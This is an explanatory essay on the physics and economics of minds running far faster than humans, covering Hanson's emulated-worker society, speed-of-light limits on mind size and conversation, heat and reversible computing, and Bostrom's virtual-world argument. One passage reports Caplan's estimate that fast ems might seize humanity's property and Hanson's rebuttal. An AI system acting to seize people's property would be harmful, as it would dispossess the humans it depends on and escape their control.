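The move could take a noticeable time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts the brain's wiring diagram at about 17 million billion bits, or two petabytes, allowing roughly 100 bits for each synapse. A link carrying 100 trillion bits a second would take 170 seconds to send it, or nearly two subjective days for a kilo-em's colleagues. An em that often visits another speed would save time by keeping most of its data on both machines and sending only what has changed.

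The speed clusters would also form a class system. Fast ems would have higher status because they tend to be bosses, use more hardware and so represent more wealth, hear news first, win more arguments and sit in the best locations. Slow ems would have lower status because they resemble retired ems and humans, whom other ems see as less competent. Hanson thinks rank would follow an em's usual speed, so a worker who sped up for a meeting with the boss would not gain much status, just as someone from a big city keeps their standing when visiting the country. Because anyone can pay to talk fast, ems would try to impress each other by talking cleverly rather than quickly.

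Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of this society. Two negotiating ems could each pay for extra speed and end up no better off, like the high-frequency traders in the previous section.

### Bodies a millimetre tall

Most ems would not need bodies. In his talk, Hanson guesses that perhaps 20 per cent of their work would be physical. A human-sized body can't keep up with a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's, because moving an arm k times faster takes k³ times the power. Hanson's solution is to shrink the body by the same factor as the mind speeds up, so an em 16 times faster than a human would be one-sixteenth as tall.

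The proportion follows from how muscles scale. If a body becomes k times smaller in every direction, each muscle's pull falls by a factor of k², because it depends on the muscle's cross-section, and each limb's mass falls by a factor of k³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it rises by a factor of k. A limb starting from rest covers a distance d in a time of √(2d/a), where a is the acceleration. With d divided by k and a multiplied by k, the movement takes 1/k as long. A person 1.7 metres tall would therefore become 1.7 millimetres tall at k = 1,000. The smaller hand moves at the same speed in metres per second as a human one, and its materials are under the same strain.

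Gravity would seem a thousand times weaker to this em. Acceleration is length divided by time squared. In the em's units, every length is k times greater and every time is k times longer, so gravity's apparent strength is 9.8 × k/k², or 9.8/k, metres per second squared. A person would feel about the same gravity on an asteroid 30 kilometres across. If the em knocked a cup off its millimetre-high table, the cup would take 14 subjective seconds to reach the floor, even without air resistance.

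Walking would be awkward for a kilo-em, because a walker relies on gravity to swing each step. *How fast do living organisms move* (2015) treats a walker of height L as an upside-down pendulum with a natural frequency of √(g/L). Making the body a thousand times shorter raises that frequency only about 32 times, so an ordinary stride would feel about 32 times too slow to the em. Hanson's proportional scaling works for movements driven by muscle, such as reaching or throwing, but the em would probably need another way to get around.

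Air would also affect a kilo-em more than it affects a full-sized human. When a body shrinks by a factor of k, its weight falls by k³ but its surface area falls by only k². A falling skydiver reaches about 55 metres a second, whereas a kilo-em would reach less than two. It could jump off a full-sized table without harm. According to Fathom, the shrunken people in the film *Dr. Cyclops* could do the same. But a light breeze of two metres a second would push on a kilo-em about as hard as gravity pulls, and could carry it away.

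The em's eyesight would be terrible. A pupil a thousand times smaller than ours is about four micrometres wide, only a few times the wavelength of visible light, and light spreads out as it passes through an opening that small. The em couldn't make out any detail smaller than about the width of a fist held at arm's length. Larger eyes or cameras elsewhere would solve this, but the body would no longer look human.

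Heat is a further problem if the brain is inside the body. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a seven-millimetre person running 260 times faster than a human on a tiny mechanical computer that consumed 16 watts. He thought such people would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. If that body lost heat only by radiation, its skin would be at about 1,500 °C. He also suggested keeping the brain elsewhere and controlling the body over a fast link, which seems far more practical.

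### Meetings, cities and travel

Ems who meet in virtual reality can leave their brains where they are, provided that the signals between them arrive quickly enough. Suppose two ems are a distance d apart. A remark and the reaction to it take 2d/c seconds to travel there and back, where c is the speed of light. For minds running at a speed-up of k, that lasts 2dk/c subjective seconds. The delay goes unnoticed if it is shorter than their reaction time, t. The greatest distance for a natural conversation is therefore

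d = ct/2k.

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, this gives 15 kilometres at k = 1,000. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the distance to 10 kilometres. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the figure used for the falling teacup, would double both distances.

The table also includes speeds eight times slower and eight times faster than a kilo-em's, to match Hanson's clusters.

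| Speed-up factor k | Greatest distance for conversation | Subjective length of a one-hour flight | Subjective wait for next-day delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 125 | 120 km | 5 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 8,000 | 1.9 km | 11 months | 22 years |

At human speed, people almost anywhere on Earth could meet this way. Kilo-ems would have to live in the same city, and ems running at 16 million times human speed would have to be within a metre of each other. Hanson concludes that most ems would crowd into a few dense cities. Faster ems would pay more to live near the centre, where they could reach the most neighbours, and slower ones would live further out. The very fastest might often live at the edge, perhaps because they could talk only to close neighbours wherever they lived.

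In a city more than 15 kilometres across, some kilo-ems would be unable to talk naturally to others on the far side. They could accept the delay, keep to their own district or slow down. Hanson expects typical speeds to rise early in the em era, as ems replace humans, and then to fall slowly as cities spread.

Delays hamper travel and trade more than conversation. Alexander gives the example of a hypersonic airliner that flies from New York to Los Angeles in an hour, which would feel like about forty days to a kilo-em passenger. Sending the mind as data would be much quicker, but goods have to be physically moved, and a ten-minute delivery across town would take a subjective week. Ems would therefore make most things close to where they used them. Hanson thinks they would have very little interest in space travel, since a seven-month trip to Mars would last more than 580 subjective years.

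Ordinary computers would also seem slow. To a kilo-em, a 2-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 2 megahertz, about the clock rate of a home computer from the late 1970s. Hanson expects programmers to split their software into parts that can run in parallel, and to give up on a great deal of software that can't be split.

### Ageing and retirement

A kilo-em (k = 1,000) would live a subjective century in 36.5 days. Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month, which the kilo-em would experience as growth of less than one per cent a year, so its job might change little during its career. At k = 125, a century-long career would take nearly ten months, and the economy would double about ten times in that period. This is why Hanson says that ems slower than kilo-ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

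Running faster doesn't extend an em's useful life in subjective time. Hanson argues that complex systems that adapt to their surroundings become less flexible with experience, and that minds would too, so after a few subjective centuries at most, an em could no longer compete with younger ones. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives a lower figure of perhaps one subjective century. At k = 1,000, even three subjective centuries of work would take less than four calendar months.

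Nobody knows how a human mind would change after 200 years, since nobody has lived that long. In 1994, Hanson suggested that very old uploads might go mad in some unknown way, or might just learn less and less. He added that employers could keep a copy from before the decline and train that instead. This would keep the clan in business but wouldn't help the old em.

An old em can retire to a slower speed. Running at a thousandth of its former speed costs a thousandth as much per clock hour, but a subjective year costs the same at any speed. Slowing down makes the em's savings last for more subjective years only because they earn interest in clock time.

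Suppose an em has saved enough to pay for S subjective years and earns interest at a rate r per clock year. The interest alone can keep it running at k = rS times human speed. In Alexander's example, an em has saved $10, a year at human speed costs $100, and the interest rate is one per cent. The em could run indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed, living one subjective week every twenty years. If the economy doubled every month and investments grew as fast, savings for one subjective year would support an em at about eight times human speed.

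A slow retiree needs the world around it to last. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of clock time before something else replaces it. In two clock years, an em retired at eight times human speed would get about sixteen subjective years, while one running at a millionth of human speed would get about a minute. Humans would be in a similar position, living through a few days while a typical em lived through years. Hanson hopes ems would treat humans as they treat their own retirees.

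### Economic growth

Hanson doesn't think fast thinking would speed up economic growth much. A kilo-em does about as much thinking per hour as a thousand ems at human speed and costs about as much to run, so an economy gets little extra labour for the same money by running ems faster instead of running more of them. The argument is weaker for serial work, such as a long proof, where a thousand slower minds can't replace one fast one.

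Faster thinking also doesn't speed up machinery. If a factory needs 30 days to build a copy of itself and spends three of them waiting for decisions, infinitely fast managers would only cut the time to 27 days.

Hanson still expects very fast growth, but mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today, a company can build more machines in a few months, but new workers take some twenty years to grow up and train. Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double in a month partly on how long factories take to make their own weight in similar equipment, which he puts at one to three months. He also extrapolates from the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, when growth sped up by a large factor each time.

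The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib in 2016, called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that bottlenecks such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources would slow everything down, and that humans, working at human speed, would have to do any essential task that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. He gave no weight to the historical trend, which has only two earlier jumps to extrapolate from.

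Caplan's point about bottlenecks is strong, because a process that depends on many inputs can grow only as fast as the scarcest of them. When a reader asked in the comments what ems would produce so much of, Hanson replied that it would mostly be what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. This explains where the output would go, but not how the ems would get planning permission or copper within a month. A questioner at Hanson's 2012 talk had worried that such rapid change might tear society apart. Hanson answered that growth will be slower if people can't cope with change beyond a certain rate, and that his scenario assumes they find ways to cope, so the monthly figure depends on that assumption.

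Caplan also argued that the speed gap makes ems dangerous to humans. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single human year would be around 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure assumes about a hundred generations per human year. At k = 1,000, a year contains forty generations of 25 years each, which lowers the chance to a still alarming 18 per cent.

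The calculation assumes that each new generation decides independently whether to rob the humans. Hanson argues that humans would be safe because ems would rely on the same laws and property rights that protected humans, and would expect to be slow retirees themselves one day. If these incentives worked, they would protect humans in every generation, so the risks would not add up as Caplan supposes. But humans would have very little time to notice and respond if the incentives failed.

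### The order of arrival

The book's economy depends on ems being the best workers available. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He had informally asked experienced researchers how far their own fields had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level. At that rate, the whole journey would take two to four centuries.

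Alexander objected in 2016 that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and had not asked neuroscientists the equivalent question about brain emulation. He also doubted that copying biology would be the quicker route, since cars don't imitate muscles and aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

Alexander was right that other kinds of AI would come before brain emulations. By late 2026, AI systems that don't copy any particular brain were writing software and proving new theorems, while nobody had emulated the brain of a human or even a mouse. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The map would show only the wiring, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

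If ems arrive, they will probably have to compete with AI that is already better at many jobs, so Hanson's predictions about their wages and numbers no longer have much support. His formula for the distance between speakers still applies to any two minds conversing at k times human speed, whether ems or AI arrive first.

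## Minds at a million and a billion times human speed: distance, size and heat

Kilo-ems can talk naturally across a city, but two minds running a million times faster than a human would have to be in the same building to do so. In 2011 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, argued that the speed of light relative to the speed of thought would shape any society of such minds. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in a clock second, so to a mind with a speed-up of k, it seems to travel 300,000/k kilometres a second.

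Cannell considered speed-ups of a million and a billion. At a million, light seems to move at 300 metres a second, slightly faster than an airliner, and a rifle bullet at about a millimetre a second. Cannell compared the bullet to a commuter, but that speed is closer to a snail's. At a billion, light seems to move at only 30 centimetres a second and takes ten subjective seconds to cross a small room. Cannell's figure for light at this speed-up, three metres a second, is ten times too high.

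| By the clock | At k = 1 million | At k = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Internet round trip of 0.2 seconds | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| File transfer of 10 seconds | 116 days | 317 years |
| Hardware upgrade of 8 hours | 913 years | 913,000 years |
| Cable carrying 8 trillion bits a second | 8 million bits a second | 8,000 bits a second |

A delay of 2.3 days per click would make browsing the web impractical, so Cannell expected fast minds to keep a copy of most of the internet nearby. Travelling as data would also be slow. Cannell estimated that a mind of 10^14 bytes would take about ten seconds to cross the Atlantic, and that this would last hundreds of thousands of subjective years at k = 1 billion. At that speed, ten seconds is actually about 300 subjective years. But Cannell's figures also imply a longer transfer, because 10^14 bytes is 8 × 10^14 bits, which would take 100 seconds over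 cables that carry 8 × 10^12 bits a second. The trip would then last about 3,200 subjective years.

More cables would shorten the transfer but not the delay before the first bit arrives, because the speed of light is fixed (Sandberg, 1999, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*).

### The size of a fast mind

The speed of light also limits how large a single mind can be. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of a tenth of a second or so. If a signal has to get from one side of a mind to the other within a tenth of a subjective second, the mind can be at most

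L = 0.1c/k

across, where c is the speed of light. At human speed this gives 30,000 kilometres, as Sandberg calculated, so one person's mind could be spread over the whole Earth. At k = 1 million the limit is 30 metres, the size of a large building. At k = 1 billion it is 3 centimetres, the size of a walnut. A machine as big as a human brain, about 15 centimetres across, reaches the limit at k = 200 million.

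A faithful brain emulation would probably have to be smaller still. Sandberg compares systems by the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses them. That number is about one for a brain a tenth of a metre across, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and neurons that take a millisecond to cycle. Keeping the same number in a machine whose signals travel at the speed of light reduces the size limits a hundredfold, to 30 centimetres at k = 1 million and 0.3 millimetres at k = 1 billion. An emulation could exceed these limits where the brain's own connections are slow, as many of its long fibres are.

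A mind with a different design could be larger. Sandberg points out that people already react faster than their brains can act as a whole, because local systems handle most of perception and movement and slower ones intervene when needed. A mind could have more such levels, with fast parts a few centimetres across and a slow top level spread over kilometres. It would be more like a well-run organisation than a fast person, because its top level would run at less than a billion times human speed.

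A mind 3 centimetres across would have plenty of room for its memories, though getting rid of its heat would be much harder. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular storage could hold 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. A ball of that width has a volume of 14 cubic centimetres, so it could store about four million copies of the brain's wiring diagram, each about 17 million billion bits.

### Heat

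A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a fast mind used the same energy for each thought, it would need 20 megawatts at a million times human speed and 20 gigawatts at a billion times, as much as twenty large nuclear reactors produce.

Engineers could remove the 20 megawatts from a building 30 metres across with 60 litres of water a second, which would warm by 80 degrees. Removing 20 gigawatts from a machine the size of a walnut would take 60 tonnes of water a second, all of it flowing through the machine. If the machine could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 100,000 °C, some eighteen times as hot as the Sun's. Sandberg puts the limit for molecular machinery at around 1,000 kelvin, or 730 °C, at which the machine would radiate only 160 watts.

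The heat problem grows so quickly because a faster mind must also be smaller. Power rises in proportion to the speedup, k, while the largest permitted volume falls by a factor of k³, so the heat per cubic centimetre rises by a factor of k⁴. Going from a million to a billion times human speed multiplies the heat per cubic centimetre by a trillion.

More efficient hardware would help. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. According to *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), switching in ordinary chips uses about a million times as much energy. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes superconducting circuits that would get within about seven times the limit across a whole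 chip. But these circuits work only near absolute zero, and refrigerating them takes far more power than running them.

Even computing at Landauer's limit may not solve the heat problem at k = 1 billion. The spiking-neuron model of a brain takes about 10^18 operations a second at human speed. If each operation erased only one bit, which is optimistic, the least possible heat would be 3 kilowatts at k = 1 million and 3 megawatts at k = 1 billion. At the higher speed, the walnut would still need nine litres of water a second to cool it. The electrophysiological model takes ten thousand times as many operations, so it would give off at least 29 watts at human speed, more than the brain itself gives off, and 29 gigawatts at k = 1 billion.

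### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Such a computer, called a reversible computer, would run a calculation, copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to a blank state.

Some circuits can produce less heat by switching more slowly. When an ordinary circuit charges a wire, it loses ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wire holds per volt) and V is the voltage. This loss is the same however slowly the circuit switches. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t, then recovers most of the charge. Thornton gives its loss as (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance. Taking ten times as long cuts the heat from each switch to a tenth, until leakage and other fixed losses account for most of the heat.

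This works badly for a fast mind. If the same circuits run k times faster, each step releases k times as much heat and there are k times as many steps per second, so the power rises by k². A design that cut the heat per step a thousandfold at k = 1 million would save nothing at k = 1 billion. Its builders could instead run many slow circuits in parallel, but steps that must happen in order would still limit the mind's speed, and 14 cubic centimetres leaves little room for extra circuits. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI hardware, rejects one current approach because the resonators it needs can be 34 micrometres wide. About 360 million cubes of that width would fill the ball.

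Limited memory adds further work. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, model a calculation as a chain of steps, with a saved checkpoint for each state the computer has to remember. A machine with room for S checkpoints can finish at most 2^(S−1) steps without erasing anything. At that limit, each extra checkpoint doubles the number of steps the machine can finish but nearly triples the number of moves, because the machine keeps recomputing states it has already cleared.

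A mixture usually uses the least energy. In one of their examples, the machine has room for four checkpoints, and an erasure takes eight times as much energy as a reversible move. The machine uses the least energy by making nine reversible moves to advance four steps and then erasing one checkpoint, for a total of 17 units. Erasing a checkpoint after every step would take 36 units. The mixture therefore saves more than half the energy but takes ten operations instead of eight. If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase every time.

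Some erasure is unavoidable. Sandberg notes that correcting an error is irreversible, since many faulty states become one correct state. A mind also can't undo what it learns from an unpredictable world, so it must eventually erase that information, which releases heat. A mind occupied mostly with its own thoughts would therefore stay cooler than one taking in a lot of new information, such as video from a thousand cameras.

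### The outer limits

Every switch takes time to change state, which limits speed independently of heat and size. The table uses the earlier assumptions that neurons fire up to 200 times a second and that each firing takes a thousand serial operations, so a subjective second takes 200,000 serial steps. The last column gives the largest size at which a signal can cross the mind in a tenth of a subjective second.

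| Limit on switching | Steps per clock second | Highest k | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2-gigahertz processor | 2 billion | 10,000 | 3 km |
| Picosecond semiconductor or optical switches | 10^12 | 5 million | 6 metres |
| Breaking of chemical bonds | 10^15 | 5 billion | 6 millimetres |
| Lloyd's bound, for each bit | 10^19 | 50 trillion | 0.6 micrometres |

Individual semiconductor and optical devices can already switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), although whole processors are much slower. The next limit is the strength of chemical bonds. Quantum mechanics implies that a switch changing 10^15 times a second involves about 7 × 10^-19 joules, slightly more than the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms, so a faster machine would start to break itself apart. If the machine erased information, heat would destroy it first. Sandberg calculates that a modest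 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, switching at this rate, would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre.

Cannell reached k = 1 billion by assuming slower parts, which run at 100 billion cycles a second, and only 100 cycles per subjective second. This allows half a cycle for each possible firing of a neuron, so the mind would have to reach the same thoughts in far fewer serial steps than a neuron-by-neuron emulation.

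A mind can't shrink below the space its memory needs. At Sandberg's figure for molecular storage, the brain's wiring diagram would fit into a ball about 0.19 millimetres across. By the tenth-of-a-second rule, a mind that size could run at up to about 160 billion times human speed. If it had to keep the brain's ratio of signal time to cycle time, it could reach only about 1.6 billion times human speed. Both estimates ignore heat and leave no room for processors, so the real maximum for ordinary matter must be lower.

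Lloyd (1999), in *Physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if all of its mass were available as energy. A quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If each operation is one such move, the computer can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. With E = mc², this limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

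Such a machine would be too hot to use on a desk. The final version of Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* puts its temperature at about 600 million degrees and compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

A single mind spread through Lloyd's one-litre computer could run at no more than about 300 million times human speed, because the machine is about 10 centimetres across and signals cannot cross it faster than light. If computing power were the only limit, Lloyd's bound would allow a speed-up of more than 10^32 for a spiking brain model that needs 10^18 operations a second. Each bit could change billions of times while light crosses the machine. The bound is therefore a better guide to how many minds could fit in a kilogram than to how fast one could think. Lloyd's 2 × 10^31 bits of memory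 would hold about a million billion minds.

Lloyd's argument also assumes that each operation takes the system to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that it doesn't have to. He describes quantum systems that carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three such states, so the number of operations per second can be arbitrarily large for a given energy. Jordan concludes that a real limit on speed needs further assumptions, such as a maximum information density and a maximum signal speed. Those two limits constrain a fast mind long before Lloyd's bound does. Ordinary computers and almost all of biology operate far below that bound, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

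### Cultural drift

Cannell's larger argument is that very fast minds would split into separate cultures, as humans did for most of history. People came up with new words and ideas faster than they could pass them on to distant groups, so their languages and customs grew apart. Fast, cheap communication has recently started to reverse this, but the ideas of very fast minds would change k times faster while messages took as long as before. The Indo-European languages took five or six thousand years to grow apart. Fast minds would experience that many years in two days at k = 1 million, and in about three minutes at k = 1 billion.

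At a million times human speed, the danger that communication delays would divide fast minds seems exaggerated. Cannell compared the delays to those of the Roman Empire and of America before the telegraph. A reply from the other side of the world would take a little over two subjective days. The Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter from Missouri to California, yet the two states remained in one country and kept a shared language. Bandwidth would be a bigger problem at first, since all the transatlantic cables of 2011 would seem like one home connection, but fast minds who wanted to stay in touch could lay more cables.

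The argument is much stronger at a billion times human speed, where a reply takes more than six years. In the age of sail, an exchange of letters between London and India could take up to two years, and the East India Company's officials often had to act without waiting for instructions. Sandberg observed in 2018 that an empire can't hold a province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to dig in. When thinking speeds up and communication doesn't, the centre has to delegate more decisions, and the provinces have more reason to break away. Cannell thought global governments and markets would be unlikely at this speed.

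Fast minds could slow down to human speed to hold a worldwide assembly, but an hour's debate would last 114,000 years for those who stayed at k = 1 billion. By the time the delegates returned, their society would probably have forgotten the assembly's purpose.

### Space exploration

Cannell also expected fast civilisations to stay close to home. Each increase in speed makes a light-year seem longer, and Cannell thought that resources would do more good if spent on better computers than on starships. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light-years away, or 42 million subjective years at k = 1 million.

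Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, reached a similar conclusion from a different scenario, in which someone starts a simulated society of AIs that runs faster than real time. Its members design better computers, which speed up the society, until thousands or millions of years of its history pass in a short time outside. Spigler estimates that 10^18 to 10^21 operations a second could be enough to start one, and supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022. He accepts that the society would still depend on the outside world for experiments and new hardware, which may limit its speed. At k = 1 million, a chip that took a month to make would arrive after more than 80,000 subjective years.

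Spigler suggests that the slowness of space travel might help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations among the galaxy's many stars. Advanced societies might decide not to colonise the galaxy because travel and communication would become "unbearable". However, he also predicts that their demand for energy would lead them to surround their stars with solar collectors within decades. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth's orbit, which is 16 subjective years at k = 1 million, so a society prepared to build and run something that large would already be used to very long delays.

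Several readers of Cannell's essay replied that a fast mind could wait. A digital mind can pause, or run slowly enough for the 42-year voyage to feel like an afternoon. That would prevent boredom, but the travellers would still arrive 42 million subjective years behind the culture they left. Another reply was that fast minds would live longer and so could be more patient. Whether they would live longer depends on how they age. A mind that lasts eighty years by the clock would spend about half its life on the voyage at any speed. If it wears out after a few subjective centuries, as Hanson expects, then at k = 1 million it would do so within a few hours of launch.

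Whether the voyage seems worthwhile also depends on how much the minds discount benefits that arrive later. Suppose they discount by 5 per cent a year. If these are clock years, a colony founded in 42 years is worth about 13 per cent of one founded today. If they are subjective years, then at k = 1 million the colony's value halves with every seven and a half minutes of delay on the clock, so a colony 42 years away is worth almost nothing. Sandberg also warns that settling other planets could fall outside the planning horizon of a rapidly changing society.

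But the discount rate doesn't have to follow the speed of thought. Yudkowsky argues in *against discount rates* that people should not care less about the future just because it is the future. People can still discount a promised benefit because it may never arrive, but speed changes only some of the risks. Asteroid strikes and power station failures don't become more frequent per clock year when minds speed up, though political upheavals among those minds probably do. One reader suggested that the natural discount rate depends on how long a mind expects to last and how far ahead it can predict. Cannell tended to agree, and added that speed makes investments in new chips seem just as slow to pay off as investments in space.

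The most damaging objection to Cannell's claim about space is that a few exceptions would be enough. Suppose that fast minds form 10,000 independent communities, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever sending out a starship. The chance that none of them does is about one in 22,000. Cannell's claim about cultural drift strengthens this objection, because communities that grow apart are more likely to include one that wants to leave. A world government could forbid launches, but Cannell thought such governments unlikely among very fast minds. The calculation would not apply if all the communities stayed home for the same reason, such as starships being impractical.

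The need for energy would also push them outward. Sandberg expects competition for resources to drive any growing civilisation to expand. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about nine billion minds at k = 1 million, if each used 20 megawatts. That is roughly the number of people alive today. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth.

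## Why a fast mind might prefer a virtual world: Bostrom's argument and Egan's novels

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a fast mind to prefer working with digital objects, because material ones would respond so slowly. His argument takes only a few sentences, and its premises are:

1. To a mind with a speed-up of k, a material object that responds in t seconds seems to take kt seconds.
2. A digital object can respond at the mind's own pace, however large k is.
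3. A mind prefers things that respond promptly.

It follows that a fast mind prefers digital objects to material ones.

On a real piano, a note sounds about a twentieth of a second after the player starts to press the key, which is more than eight minutes to a mind at k = 10,000. If robot hands played a three-minute piece at the proper tempo, it would last three subjective weeks. A virtual piano could sound each note a twentieth of a *subjective* second after the mind pressed the key, and the whole piece would take 18 milliseconds of clock time.

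The waiting time of kt is simple arithmetic, and digital objects can keep pace if somebody supplies enough computing power. The preference for prompt responses is a psychological claim, which seems safe for a brain emulation because people hate delays. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the digital object does the job equally well. A pianist who wants to hear some music can use a virtual or a physical piano, but one who has promised to play at a human friend's wedding needs the physical one.

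A fast mind might have other remedies besides a virtual environment. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group summary, says that it might cope partly by being "very tiny, or virtual", and Bostrom also suggests that it might deal mainly with other fast minds.

A tiny body could keep pace with the mind, as in Hanson's society. At k = 10,000, a hand 18 centimetres long would shrink to 18 micrometres, about a quarter of the width of a hair. The mind could assemble microscopic machines at what felt like a normal pace, but it still couldn't play the piano, because the keys and hammers would move no faster than before.

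A fast mind can avoid slow conversation by talking to other fast minds, provided they live close enough, which at k = 10,000 is within about 1.5 kilometres. They also need somewhere to meet, so in practice fast companions and a virtual world go together. In Hanson's society, for example, most ems work in virtual offices with colleagues of similar speed.

### What the virtual world must do

People who wear virtual-reality headsets generally need about 90 pictures a second. The view also has to change within about 20 milliseconds of a head movement, or the scenery seems to swim and the wearer may feel sick. An emulation with human senses would need the same rate and delay in subjective time. At k = 10,000, it would need about 900,000 pictures per clock second, and the view would have to change within about 2 microseconds.

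The computer must be close enough to respond within 20 subjective milliseconds, a fifth of the tenth of a second allowed for conversation. At k = 10,000, it must therefore be within 300 metres.

| Speed-up factor k | Pictures per clock second | Latency by the clock | Greatest distance to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 20 microseconds | 3 km |
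| 10,000 | 900,000 | 2 microseconds | 300 m |
| 1 million | 90 million | 20 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 1 billion | 90 billion | 20 picoseconds | 3 mm |

These distances are overestimates, because they leave no time to compute the picture. If the signal travels through optical fibre and the computer spends half of the 2 microseconds working, 300 metres falls to about 100. At a billion times human speed, the computer would have to sit inside the mind, beside the parts that handle sight and movement.

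Conversation works with longer delays than moving one's own head does, and a tenth of a second does it little harm. A computer near each mind can draw the room, while data on other people's movements arrives slightly late from further away. Online games already work like this. But a mind that pushes a door controlled by a distant computer must wait for that computer to respond. Hanson notes that an em whose virtual body strays too far from its brain will react with a delay. A kilo-em in London visiting a virtual room run from New York would wait at least 37 subjective seconds to see the door start to move.

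The scenery needs far less computing than the mind that looks at it. A good graphics card does about 10^14 operations a second, while a spiking-neuron model of a brain needs 10^18 to run at human speed. Both figures grow in proportion to the speedup k, so the scenery remains about a ten-thousandth of the total. The program can also skip whatever nobody is looking at. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, the software stores an unwatched mirror as just a number for how much it reflects, and fills in the image if somebody turns towards it.

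Simulated people are the expensive part of a virtual world. A character who could pass for human in a long friendship might need as much computing as the mind it befriended, and Hanson expects such characters to be too expensive for most ems. Spending time with other residents who pay for their own computing is much cheaper.

Producing each picture quickly enough is harder than doing the total amount of work. At 900,000 pictures a second, the computer has 1.1 microseconds for each one. Fetching an item from ordinary computer memory takes around a tenth of a microsecond, so there is time for about eleven fetches in a row. The A100 chip's quickest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, the time available for four pictures. Adding more of today's graphics cards wouldn't solve this. However, any machine able to run the mind at this speed would probably be quick enough, because it would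 already compute a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity every 10 nanoseconds, or more than a hundred such steps per picture.

### Cost by the clock and by the subjective hour

A subjective hour of virtual scenery contains 324,000 pictures, whether it lasts an hour or a third of a second by the clock. The computing needed for scenery, like that needed to run an em, therefore stays roughly level per subjective hour and rises in proportion to k per clock hour.

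Suppose rendering the scenery at human speed takes one 500-watt graphics card, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A subjective hour of scenery then costs five cents. At k = 10,000, the mind goes through 10,000 such hours in one clock hour, which costs $500 and uses 5 megawatts. A clock year of scenery costs about $4.4 million and lasts 10,000 subjective years. Running the mind itself on the same hardware would cost $500 per *subjective* hour and take 50 gigawatts, so anyone who could afford to think this fast could easily afford the scenery.

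Material comforts are almost free for a fast mind, but they aren't much use because physical objects move so slowly. At k = 10,000, a room that rents for $1,000 a month costs ten cents per subjective month, and its door takes nearly three subjective hours to open.

### Slow computers in a fast world

Computers would seem even slower to a mind living in such a world than to a kilo-em. At k = 10,000, a 2-gigahertz processor completes 200,000 cycles per subjective second. Cannell pointed out that faster chips wouldn't help a mind that runs on the same hardware. If the chips double in speed and the mind speeds up with them, the processor still completes 200,000 cycles per subjective second.

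A virtual world can therefore give the mind experience and company at its own pace, but not quick answers about nature. For example, a program that simulates a protein's motion by following every atom advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, and each step depends on the one before. One millisecond of motion takes 500 billion steps. At a microsecond per step, roughly the pace of the fastest special-purpose machines, the simulation would take almost six days, or nearly 160 subjective years.

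The real protein would do it in a millisecond, which is ten subjective seconds. Molecules are small enough to move quickly even for a fast mind, so the material object responds far sooner than the digital one. Setting up the experiment would still take hours or days by the clock. But this is an exception to Bostrom's premise about digital objects, because an accurate copy of a material object can be much slower than the original.

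Simulations are also limited to the laws that their programmers know. Hutter thinks that discovering new physics would be hard or impossible in a virtual world. Inhabitants who were cut off from outside and knew how their world's program worked would already have its theory of everything. But that theory would describe the program, and a virtual particle collider could never reveal a particle that nobody had thought to include.

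### *Permutation City*

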